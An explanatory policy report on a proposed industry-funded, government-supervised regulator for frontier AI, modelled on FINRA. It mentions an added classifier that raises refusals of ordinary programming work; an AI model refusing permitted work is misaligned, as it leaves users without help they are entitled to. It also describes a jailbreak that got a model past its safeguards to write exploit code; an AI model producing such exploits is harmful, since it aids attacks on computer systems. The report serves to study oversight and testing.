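# Hybrid public-private regulators for frontier AI modelled on securities and brokerage regulators

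## What is being proposed, and what prompted it

A hybrid regulator for artificial intelligence would be a private body that the AI industry funds and a government agency oversees. Its main job would be to test the most powerful AI models before their public release. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, published a version of this proposal in July 2026, under which the federal government would oversee the body. A company would give the body a finished model up to 30 days before launch. The body's experts would then test whether the model can help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and whether it deceives people or acts on its own in dangerous ways. Companies would take part voluntarily at first. Once the tests had been shown to work, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

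Within a day, the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI had endorsed the plan, according to TechCentral, a South African technology news site. Hassabis modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that regulates US broker-dealers under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator. Eastland and Cook reported for Bloomberg that same week that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan, for an AI regulator that would report to the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. Mark Thomas, a Harvard Law School graduate who has worked in the White House budget office, had proposed a FINRA for AI in April and set out how to build one in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (2026).

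### The terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and the companies that build such models are called frontier developers. Each proposal defines the frontier differently, but Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were frontier models by any definition when they came out in the summer of 2026. In pre-release review, an outside body tests a model before its developer offers it to the public, as government testers did with Sol.

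Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that determine how the model responds. The Chinese company Zhipu released its latest model with open weights. Timing matters more for these models than for others because no authority can recall the weights once they are released.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body, made up of or funded by an industry, that writes and enforces rules for that industry. For example, the Hollywood studios' trade association runs the film ratings system, and no government agency oversees it. In a supervised SRO, a government agency (the supervisor) can approve, change or overturn the body's rules and penalties. FINRA is a supervised SRO with the SEC as its supervisor, and Thomas notes that Congress has used the same form for futures trading, electricity grid reliability and horse racing.

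A regulator is captured when it serves the firms it regulates instead of the public. If three large developers controlled the testing body, they could pick tests that their own models already pass and that a start-up could not afford to take. Suspicion of capture arose well before any such body existed. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, recalls that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering".

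A supervised SRO falls between voluntary self-regulation and direct regulation by a government agency. Under purely voluntary self-regulation, companies agree on tests among themselves and any of them can walk away. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, doubts that this can work. He argues that international standard-setters such as the Basel banking committee succeeded because non-compliance carried real penalties, and that without penalties "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". Under direct regulation, a government agency runs the tests and makes the decisions itself. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June for an agency modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, with a statutory power to block unsafe models. A supervised SRO gets its money and much of its expertise from the industry, and its power to compel companies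 from the state. Membership is mandatory, the rules are legally binding, and members can appeal against decisions to the supervisor and then to a federal court. Hassabis's body would start close to voluntary self-regulation and move towards the supervised model.

### Who tests models now

The United States already has an AI testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it is weak. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards and is not a regulator. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), CAISI mainly evaluates models before release for national security risks, chiefly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with the major developers. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to this testing, which OpenAI and Anthropic had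 already accepted, and CAISI said it had done 40 evaluations so far. As of July it also developed standards, coordinated with other agencies and other countries, and assessed the AI capabilities of foreign adversaries.

CAISI can test a model and report its findings, but it has no power of its own to stop a release. The government used a different mechanism when it stopped one in June 2026.

### The order of 2 June

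On its first day in office, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era requirement that AI companies submit safety tests to the government (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). After Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model whose skill at finding and exploiting software flaws alarmed officials and business leaders, the administration began looking for a way to see such models early.

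The result was *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. It gave a group of departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified benchmarks for the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. The benchmarks would include a threshold above which the director of the National Security Agency would designate a model a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model crossed the threshold, give the government access for up to 30 days, and choose together with the government which "trusted partners" would get the model early.

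The 30 days come before the release to those trusted partners. The order sets no interval between the partners' access and the public launch, although some press accounts described the period as 30 days before "broader release". According to BGR Group (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, a draft that the administration rejected in May had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry had wanted 14. The threshold measures only cyber capability, while the tests Hassabis has in mind also cover biology and deception.

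The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". White House officials have since described this as a bar on licensing, but the text is somewhat weaker. It does not create a licence, and a general clause further down preserves the authority that departments already hold by law, which included export control.

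### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. At 5:21 that Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a government directive that invoked export controls to forbid access by any foreign national, inside or outside the country, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

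Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Over the following days, it emerged that the cause was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. They had asked Fable 5 to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and the model had identified several vulnerabilities and written code to exploit one of them.

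Anthropic considered this trivial. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the exercise, weaker models found the same flaws, and every model it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. Competitors' models with the same ability stayed on sale throughout. Anthropic's tests deserve some caution because the company was checking a report about its own product. But CAISI also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong.

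The procedural complaint has had more influence on the debate since. Anthropic asked for "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", without denying that the government should be able to block a dangerous release. It said that if one narrow jailbreak were generally enough to recall a model, every developer would have to halt new releases. Anthropic had a point about the missing standard. In the weeks before launch, the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private groups had spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards. The model was still shut down three days after launch, because nobody had agreed how bad a jailbreak must be before a model comes off the market. Anthropic has since begun to draft a scale for this with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would score a jailbreak on how much capability it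 adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it enables, how much work it takes to turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it.

Without criteria, people also had to guess at the government's motives. Trump had ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military contract terms, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said he could not tell whether the June directive was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". The security researcher Peter Girnus was less sympathetic, saying that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release should expect a government to believe it.

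The Commerce Department lifted the controls in stages. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic on 26 June that some access to Mythos 5 could resume, and a set of US organisations regained access. Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also causes more refusals for programmers doing ordinary work. The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day after nearly three weeks off the market. In *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, Sobhan (2026) reports that, according to Lutnick's letter, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances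 changed or Anthropic did not meet its commitments. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the result a fragile truce.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House's cyber and science policy offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners. This was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. OpenAI complied the next day. It sent names of partners to the government, which gave feedback. Roughly 20 partners got access, according to Quartz (2026).

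In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary but wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them, including cyber defenders. The company said it was cooperating because this seemed the fastest way to a general release. Eastland and Cook report that both companies thought the government's steps were excessive for the safety problems that officials had identified.

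CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer its questions. Sol went on general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks, but Fortune (2026) noted that he did not detail them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published the same day, reports that Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. It is unclear how much of this OpenAI had planned anyway.

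Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the government had approved Sol. A White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions belong to the companies. The official was probably right as a matter of law, but the Commerce Department had just taken a rival's best model off the market overnight, which made it hard for OpenAI to treat a request from the same administration as optional. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab calls the arrangement "a backdoor licensing regime". Its critics worry most that it has no published criteria and no appeal, so an official could favour one company over another and the loser could not challenge the decision.

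### Why competitors would want a common rule

A developer that holds back a finished model for a month of testing loses some customers to rivals that keep selling. Every company might think the month worthwhile and still skip it, because none can count on the others to wait. If all of them must wait, none loses customers to a less cautious rival. The events of June strengthened this old argument, because Fable 5 sat idle while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on sale, and Sol was then held back while others sold. Anthropic's account ends by asking for rules "applied equally across frontier model developers". Thomas adds a more self-interested motive, which is that companies like to see their rivals inspected.

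The argument holds only where the rule applies. In the same week that Hassabis published his plan, the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which rivals more expensive American systems, and AI-related shares fell. Sacks criticised America for "tying itself in knots", partly through the push for government approval of models. The officials working on Bessent's plan drew the opposite lesson and sped up their work, hoping to give the industry clearer rules. Wheeler suspects that a process limited to the companies "solves the companies' problems" and lets governments appear to be acting.

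A new body alone would not have prevented the Fable 5 shutdown either. It would have tested the model against a published protocol, and it could have treated the Amazon finding as a flaw to patch. But Hassabis's plan leaves the Commerce Department's export-control powers in place, and an administration determined to use them could have bypassed the body. The R Street Institute, a think tank, warned after the shutdown that the order had become "a standing policy tool" for use against any lab that becomes inconvenient.

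## How FINRA regulates brokers under the SEC

FINRA is a not-for-profit company that regulates broker-dealers, which are firms that trade securities for customers (as brokers) or on their own account (as dealers). Its authority over them goes back to a 1938 federal law.

### Why Congress chose a private body

For more than a century the New York Stock Exchange wrote and enforced its own rules with little government involvement. The crash of 1929 discredited that arrangement, as did congressional hearings in 1934 that exposed how badly the exchange had investigated market manipulation. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required stock exchanges to register with the new SEC, which oversaw them as they continued to regulate their own members.

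The Act set up no equivalent for dealers who traded over the counter, directly with one another and with customers instead of on an exchange. These dealers had run a trade association since 1912. According to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, it had no power to enforce its standards, and many members preferred this. In 1933 a New Deal statute gave legal force to codes of conduct that industries wrote for themselves, and the investment bankers wrote one. Their code had been in effect for about eighteen months when the Supreme Court struck down the statute in 1935. The bankers kept a voluntary association going, but within a few years its leaders and the SEC agreed that it could not regulate the market without legal status.

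Senator Francis Maloney introduced a bill in January 1938. The SEC had drafted most of it, and a committee drawn mainly from large firms then worked on revisions, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The FINRA Donation*. The Maloney Act became law that June and allowed private associations of dealers to register with the SEC and regulate their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered in August 1939 and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The drafters had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but brokers have only ever had one. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA.

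Hassabis's plan also starts with voluntary participation. The dealers tried that and ended up asking for a law, but one industry's experience in the 1930s is weak evidence of how AI companies would behave.

The SEC's 2004 *Concept Release Concerning Self-Regulation* sets out several reasons why Congress left the work in private hands. In 1938 Congress warned that regulation by the government alone would mean "a pronounced expansion" of the SEC, with more branch offices and much more public spending. Congress also thought that people close to the trade would understand its practices better than officials could. A private association could hold its members to ethical standards that are hard to write into a statute, such as "just and equitable principles of trade". The firms also preferred inspection by their peers to inspection by the government.

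The same SEC release acknowledges that an organization that both serves and regulates its members has a conflict of interest. If its staff fear the members, they may write too few rules and enforce them weakly. Congress knew this and expected the SEC to make up for it, though at first from a distance. William O. Douglas, an early SEC chairman, wanted the government to keep "the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door, loaded, well oiled", in the hope of never using it. According to the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Congress lost patience with this approach in 1975 and gave the SEC wider power to review and rewrite private rules, and the SEC has since become more directly involved.

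### Membership and licensing

A broker-dealer has to register with the SEC. Under the U.S. Code, that registration does not take effect until the firm has joined a registered securities association. A firm that trades only on a single exchange and belongs to it is exempt, and the SEC can exempt others. FINRA is the only such association for general brokerage, so a firm that wants to deal with the public almost always has to join it.

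FINRA has little freedom to choose its members. The U.S. Code requires an association like FINRA to admit any registered broker-dealer, with some exceptions, and to be able to enforce the law and its own rules against its members. If FINRA rejects a firm, the firm can go to the SEC, which has the power under Section 19 of the Exchange Act to order FINRA to admit it. This prevents established brokers from using FINRA to keep out competitors, at least by refusing them membership.

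FINRA had 3,184 member firms in 2025, of which 2,832 were small. The total has been falling, mostly because there are fewer small firms.

FINRA also licenses the people who sell and trade securities at member firms, who are called registered representatives. There were 639,723 of them in 2025, and they have to pass qualification exams. FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026) reports more than 322,000 exams for the year, including some that FINRA runs for other regulators. Firms file a form when a representative joins, leaves or has something new to disclose, and FINRA processed 1.65 million such filings. Licensing people as well as firms makes it harder to escape a penalty by changing employer. If FINRA bars a broker for stealing from customers, no other member firm can take that broker on.

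### Fees, budget and staff

FINRA costs taxpayers nothing. Its operating budget for 2026 is $1.224 billion, according to FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026), about 10% less than it budgeted for 2025. Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (2026) puts the budget slightly higher, at $1.3 billion, and describes it as almost as large as the SEC's.

The cut followed a reorganization in which FINRA offered staff a voluntary buyout. FINRA had about 3,700 employees at the end of 2025, down from about 4,200 a year earlier. Two thirds of the operating budget, $808 million, goes to the department that examines firms, monitors the markets and brings disciplinary cases. Another $59 million pays for a forum where investors and brokers settle disputes through arbitration or mediation.

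FINRA expects operating revenues of $1,623 million in 2026. About $1,089 million comes from three regulatory fees: an annual charge on each firm's gross revenue, an annual charge for each registered representative, and a fee on trades. Users of services such as exams, registration and advertisement review pay another $420 million. The remaining $114 million comes mainly from stock exchanges that hire FINRA to police their markets.

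FINRA's fees are tied to firms' revenue and trading volume, so its income grows in good years whether or not its costs do. It collected more than it needed in 2024 and 2025, and its board, which has both industry and public members, approved $150 million in rebates to firms. FINRA also holds a $2.3 billion reserve, which a new AI regulator would lack at the start. It built up the reserve largely from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock market between 2000 and 2006.

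FINRA's financial report shows higher spending, with expenses of $1,716 million for 2025. It follows different accounting rules and includes FINRA's subsidiaries, one of which runs the national database of stock and options trades.

### Examinations and surveillance

FINRA carried out 970 routine examinations of member firms in 2025, fewer than one for every three members, and chose the firms by risk. It also conducted more than 6,500 examinations or investigations for cause, meaning in response to something specific. Investors are one source of leads, and FINRA reviewed about 15,000 of their complaints during the year.

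FINRA gets most of its information about trading directly from the markets. Its computers process an average of 884.9 billion market events a day, including orders, quotes and completed trades. The daily average in 2020 was 315.4 billion, according to FINRA's *Key Statistics*. Software searches this data for patterns that suggest manipulation or insider trading. Because the data covers trading in all US-listed shares and options, FINRA can follow a scheme spread over several exchanges. When the suspect is outside its jurisdiction, or the matter looks like a crime, FINRA refers the case to the SEC, another regulator or law enforcement. It made 1,729 of these referrals in 2025.

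This access to raw market data means that FINRA does not have to rely on a broker's own account of what the broker did. But apart from reviewing some securities offerings in advance, FINRA mostly supervises how firms behave and does not test what they sell. It is therefore a less useful example for pre-release review, the main task Hassabis has in mind for an AI body, than its popularity in the debate would suggest.

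Some problems that FINRA staff find do not lead to a disciplinary case. FINRA has recently expanded a programme that alerts firms to possible systemic faults and lets them fix these informally before a formal review begins.

### Discipline and appeals

When investigators find what looks like a violation, FINRA's enforcement staff can bring a disciplinary case against the firm, the individuals involved, or both. The accused can settle by signing a letter of acceptance, waiver and consent, in which they accept a penalty and give up the right to a hearing. A hearing panel decides contested cases. FINRA's hearing officers work outside its enforcement department, and people from other member firms can serve as adjudicators in some cases.

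A party can appeal a hearing panel's decision to the National Adjudicatory Council, a FINRA body with members from inside and outside the industry. The council also maintains the published Sanction Guidelines, which it and the hearing panels use to set penalties. FINRA can order restitution to customers, fine or suspend a firm or person, expel a firm, or bar a person from the industry.

Once a penalty is final within FINRA, section 19 requires FINRA to notify the SEC promptly. The firm or person has 30 days from receiving that notice to ask the SEC for a review, and the SEC can also take up a case on its own. Under section 19, asking for a review does not by itself suspend the penalty, but FINRA's Rule 9370 suspends any penalty except a bar or an expulsion until the SEC decides. The SEC must decide whether the accused did what FINRA found, whether that conduct broke the rules, and whether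 FINRA applied those rules in line with the purposes of the Exchange Act. If it cannot find all of this, it must set the penalty aside. If it can, it may still cancel or reduce a penalty that is excessive or that restricts competition without good reason. The review provisions do not allow it to increase a penalty, so an appeal carries little risk beyond legal fees. Thomas notes that the last appeal, after the SEC, is to a federal court.

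FINRA's biggest fine of 2025 was $26 million, imposed on Robinhood Financial and Robinhood Securities, two arms of the company behind the trading app, for supervisory failures and violations of anti-money-laundering rules. The fine made up about a third of all the money that FINRA collected in fines that year. Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* treats the case as a settlement, which means that FINRA and the firms agreed on the penalty without a hearing panel ruling or an appeal to the SEC or a court.

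FINRA also brings smaller cases, including two described in its *News Releases & Statements*. In one, it barred a former LPL Financial representative for moving $1,731,000 from two customers' accounts into an outside bank account. In the other, it fined American Portfolios Financial Services $400,000 for poor supervision of its recommendations to customers and ordered the firm to pay them more than $1.2 million in restitution.

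In 2025, FINRA imposed $77.6 million in fines and ordered $17.1 million in restitution. The fines include $3.4 million of disgorgement, which is money that offenders had gained from their violations. FINRA also barred 187 people and suspended 235, and it suspended four firms and expelled one.

FINRA keeps the fines it collects, which gives it a reason to impose more of them. According to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*, FINRA sets no target for fines, prepares its operating budget as if it would collect none, and does not consider them when setting pay. Its board may spend the money only on certain purposes, such as new technology, training and investor education. These are FINRA's own principles, however, and its board reviews them every two years.

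Lately the more common worry has been that FINRA brings too few cases. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. Brian Rubin, a partner at the firm, told InvestmentNews that the drop could reflect several years of stock market gains, a decline in the number of broker-dealers, and FINRA resolving more problems without enforcement. He may be right, but the number of cases would also fall if FINRA had become more lenient.

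### How a rule changes

FINRA cannot put an ordinary rule into force by itself. It first asks its members, investors and others to comment on a draft, and then files the proposal with the SEC under section 19(b) of the Exchange Act, with a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The SEC publishes a notice, and anyone may comment. Publication starts a series of deadlines, which would fall as follows for a proposal published on 1 March.

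| Days after publication | Date | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 31 March | The SEC may approve from this day, or earlier if it publishes a good reason |
| 45 | 15 April | The SEC must approve the rule, disapprove it, or open proceedings on whether to disapprove it |
| 90 | 30 May | The latest date for that step, if the SEC gives reasons for an extension or FINRA consents to one |
| 180 | 28 August | If the SEC opened proceedings, it must decide by this day |
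| 240 | 27 October | The latest date for a decision, again with published reasons or FINRA's consent |

The SEC must approve a proposed FINRA rule if it finds the rule consistent with the Exchange Act and the SEC's own regulations, and must otherwise disapprove it. In principle, it may not reject a rule merely because it would have written a different one. If the SEC opens proceedings, it must tell FINRA its possible grounds for disapproval and give FINRA a chance to be heard.

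If the SEC misses its deadline, the rule counts as approved. Congress also prevented the agency from stalling by delaying publication. When FINRA posts a proposal on its website, the SEC has 15 days to send it to the Federal Register, the government's official journal. If it doesn't, the deadlines run from the day of the website posting. The SEC can still delay a proposal at the start by returning a badly prepared filing, but it must do so within seven business days, or within 21 calendar days if the filing is unusually long and complex.

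Minor changes follow a quicker procedure and take effect on the day FINRA files them. They include changes to fees, matters of internal administration, interpretations of existing rules, and anything else the SEC has added by rule. The SEC may suspend such a change without a hearing within 60 days of the filing, but it must then open the same proceedings as for an ordinary rule and decide whether to approve the change. Anything FINRA did under the rule before the suspension remains valid. The SEC can also allow any rule to take effect at once when investors or the markets need immediate protection.

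Fees bring in over a billion dollars a year, so calling them minor may seem odd, but FINRA gave plenty of warning of its latest increases. Its board approved a multi-year plan in March 2024 and then filed it with the SEC. Charges for reviewing advertisements rose in January 2025, and fees for branch offices and representatives rose in January 2026.

Thomas points out that both procedures are much faster than legislation or litigation. He would let an AI regulator use the quicker one to update its benchmarks and testing protocols as models improve. The present wording would not always allow that. A clarification of how to run an existing test might pass as an interpretation, but a new required test looks more like a new rule, which would have to go through the ordinary procedure. That can take eight months, on top of drafting and consultation. A statute for AI would have to list test updates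 among the changes eligible for the quicker procedure, or let the supervisor add them.

Under section 19(c), the SEC can add to, delete from or cancel FINRA's rules without waiting for FINRA to propose a change. It must publish the text of the change with its reasons, let people comment in writing and in person, and keep a transcript of the oral comments. When it adopts the change, it must explain its conclusions on any disputed facts it relied on. The new text then becomes part of FINRA's rulebook, and FINRA must enforce it like any other rule.

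### What makes firms comply

A firm that FINRA expels loses the membership its registration depends on, so for most brokers expulsion means closing the business. FINRA seldom expels firms. It expelled 19 from 2020 to 2024 and one in 2025, out of more than 3,000 members. It may also no longer be able to expel a firm quickly, because a federal appeals court found in a preliminary ruling that FINRA probably cannot use an expedited process to do so before the SEC has reviewed the case. But the possibility of expulsion strengthens FINRA's lesser penalties, because a firm that might otherwise ignore a fine or refuse to open its books has to consider that it could lose its business.

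The SEC can also take action against firms itself, so they are not safe just because FINRA is lenient. Under *15 USC 78o*, the SEC can censure a broker-dealer, restrict its activities, suspend it for up to twelve months or revoke its registration. It must hold a hearing first, and the grounds include wilful false statements in the firm's filings. Section 19 also allows the SEC to expel a firm from FINRA if it finds that the firm wilfully broke the securities laws.

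FINRA has a legal duty to enforce these laws and its own rules. If it fails to do so without a reasonable excuse, the U.S. Code gives the SEC power to censure it, limit its activities, or suspend or revoke its registration. The SEC can also remove a FINRA officer or director who has failed in that duty or wilfully abused the position. In 1996, when FINRA was still the NASD, the SEC brought proceedings against it over price collusion among dealers.

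If the SEC revoked FINRA's registration, more than 3,000 firms would no longer belong to the kind of association that the law requires them to join. Unless the SEC exempted them or had a replacement ready, the legal status of much of the brokerage business would be uncertain. The threat of revocation is therefore not very credible, and the SEC's practical hold over FINRA comes from its lesser powers to rewrite FINRA's rules, overturn its penalties, restrict what it does and remove the people who run it.

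## Other self-regulators, and how well the model has worked

Outside brokerage, Congress has divided the work between private regulators and the government in several ways. The table compares five of these arrangements with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which nuclear operators created and no government agency supervises. CFTC stands for the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and FERC for the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

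| Body | Who writes the rules | Who enforces them | Who chooses the board | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchanges | Each exchange, with SEC approval | The exchange, often through FINRA, and the SEC | The exchange, with some seats for member firms | Listed companies, traders and buyers of market data |
| National Futures Association (NFA) | NFA, subject to CFTC review | NFA and the CFTC | Members elect industry directors; the board picks public ones | Member firms and futures customers |
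| Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) | MSRB, with SEC approval | FINRA, the SEC and bank regulators | The board picks its own successors | Bond dealers and municipal advisors |
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) | PCAOB, with SEC approval | PCAOB and the SEC | The SEC | Mostly public companies, plus broker-dealers |
| North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | NERC; FERC approves or sends back | NERC, regional bodies and FERC | Members elect independent trustees | Electricity customers, through charges on utilities |
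| INPO | INPO | INPO, without legal penalties | Member companies | Member companies |

### What each design offers

The stock exchanges are the only self-regulators that compete with each other. Thomas points out that a company can choose which exchange to list on, and so which rules to follow, while a broker has only FINRA. Competition gives an exchange a reason to keep its rules practical, but also to relax them when it fears losing a listing. An exchange with two thousand listed companies loses little if one leaves over a strict rule, but an AI testing body with six members would lose a sixth of its membership, and perhaps a larger share of its income, if one left for a more lenient rival.

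The NFA is the self-regulator most like FINRA. It regulates firms that deal in futures and swaps, and most of them have to join. A new NFA rule can take effect ten days after the CFTC receives it unless the CFTC decides to review it, while a FINRA rule can take eight months. Futures law is a better template than securities law on this point for an AI body whose tests need to keep up with the models.

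Congress created the Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board (MSRB) in 1975 to write rules for firms that sell state and city bonds. The board has no inspectors and cannot fine anyone. This removes one conflict of interest, since its rule-writers never have to decide whether to punish a firm that helps fund the board. But they also learn about violations second-hand. An AI body modelled on the MSRB would write the tests and leave CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, to run them.

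The PCAOB is the least private of these bodies. It registers the firms that audit public companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and disciplines them. Congress set it up in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, to replace the audit profession's self-regulation. The SEC appoints its five members and approves its budget every year. Audit firms pay little of the cost. According to the SEC's announcement, republished by Newsfile as *SEC Approves 2026 PCAOB Budget and Accounting Support Fee* (2026), a fee raises $306.0 million for 2026, with $280.3 million coming from public companies and $25.7 million from broker-dealers. Audit firms therefore cannot leave the PCAOB short of money by refusing to fund it. An AI version might charge the large businesses that buy access to frontier models.

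The audit market also resembles frontier AI more than brokerage does, because a few firms dominate it. Hundreds of firms are registered with the PCAOB, but four audit most large American companies. A regulator can become too close to firms in such a concentrated market, as when PCAOB staff leaked inspection plans to KPMG.

NERC began as a voluntary council of utilities after a large blackout in 1965. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people, and two years later Congress made reliability standards mandatory. FERC can approve a standard or send it back, but it cannot write one. It can also order NERC to propose a standard on a particular subject. In March 2014, after attackers had shot transformers at a California substation, FERC gave NERC 90 days to propose rules for physical security. NERC met the deadline, and FERC approved the standard that November. A supervisor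 with few AI experts could use such a power to demand a test for a newly discovered danger without designing the test itself.

### Pressure on the PCAOB and the MSRB

In 2025 House Republicans tried to abolish the PCAOB through a budget bill and hand its work to the SEC. The Senate parliamentarian, who rules on what such a bill may contain, blocked the attempt. CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Gets New Life—For Now—Thanks to the Senate's Nonpartisan Referee* reports that lawmakers could still bring the proposal back, and that the SEC could replace the board on its own.

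The SEC did that in January 2026, when it named a new chairman and three other new members to the PCAOB. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that such turnover has happened before when administrations changed. Appointment by a government agency evidently does not keep the industry off a board, since the new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, had spent forty years at Ernst & Young, one of the four big audit firms, according to Newsfile's *SEC Appoints New Chairman and Board Members to PCAOB* (2026).

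The same month, the SEC approved a PCAOB budget 9.4% smaller than the year before, cutting the chairman's pay by 52% and other members' by 42%. In March the SEC advertised for managers of its own new group to enforce auditing standards. National Law Review's *Reading Between the Lines* (2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer against auditors. The SEC's chief accountant had just complained that audit firms "slow roll" PCAOB cases because the law keeps those cases confidential until they end.

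The PCAOB still has an enforcement arm, though. In August it was planning to close its investor advocate's office (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). In November it divided its enforcement division into five units, including one for the global audit networks and one called "super intelligence" (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The board has survived, but within a year its supervisor replaced most of its members, cut its budget and began to build a rival to its main enforcement function, all without a new law. An AI body with a government-appointed board would be open to the same treatment from any administration that disliked its decisions.

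Congress is considering a milder change at the MSRB, whose board now has a majority of members from outside the industry. A bill introduced in February 2026 would give the industry the majority. It would also let the SEC appoint the first chair and all initial members of the new board within 180 days, according to congress.wiki's *Municipal Securities Rulemaking Board Reform Act of 2026*. The bill went to committee, and the MSRB was still filing rule changes with the SEC that summer.

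### Madoff and Stanford

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme for decades from a firm that FINRA examined regularly. He told investors he was trading shares and options for them, but he made no trades and paid earlier investors with later investors' money. When he confessed in December 2008, losses were an estimated $64 billion, including the profits he had invented.

FINRA's board asked four of its public governors to find out what had gone wrong. Their lawyers read examination files from 2003 to 2009 and interviewed FINRA staff 60 times. *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program* (Bowsher, Brown and colleagues, 2009) describes how Madoff kept the fraud apart from his brokerage, which was a real and successful business. He ran the fraud from a separate floor, used a separate bank for it, and told FINRA that he had no customer accounts.

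In 2006 the SEC made Bernard Madoff register as an investment adviser, and he declared that he managed about $17 billion for 23 clients. FINRA operated the database that held this declaration, under a contract with the SEC, but most of its examiners had no access to it. One examiner visited Madoff's firm alone early in 2007. His superiors described him as experienced and thorough, but he never saw the filing.

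Examiners also overlooked a clue at Cohmad Securities, a small broker that Madoff partly owned and that brought him investors. Cohmad told FINRA that Madoff's firm was paying it to route trades to the New York Stock Exchange. Such fees should vary with the number of trades, yet the payment was exactly $581,150.17 in each of eight months in 2005.

The committee blamed FINRA's "virtual total reliance on data provided by member firms" and recommended checking that data with banks and independent auditors. The NFA caught a similar fraud with such a check in 2012. Russell Wasendorf, the head of the futures broker Peregrine Financial, had stolen more than $200 million from customers over nearly twenty years, while the NFA was auditing his firm. He forged bank statements and intercepted the auditors' letters to his bank. His scheme collapsed when the NFA began to obtain balances from banks electronically.

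Madoff had strong connections to his regulator. He had chaired Nasdaq, his brother had been vice chair of the NASD's board, and his son had sat on the council that hears disciplinary appeals. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that these connections won him lenient treatment. They were FINRA governors reviewing FINRA, and they interviewed nobody outside it, so their finding deserves less weight than an outsider's would. But their explanation of the failure does not depend on favouritism.

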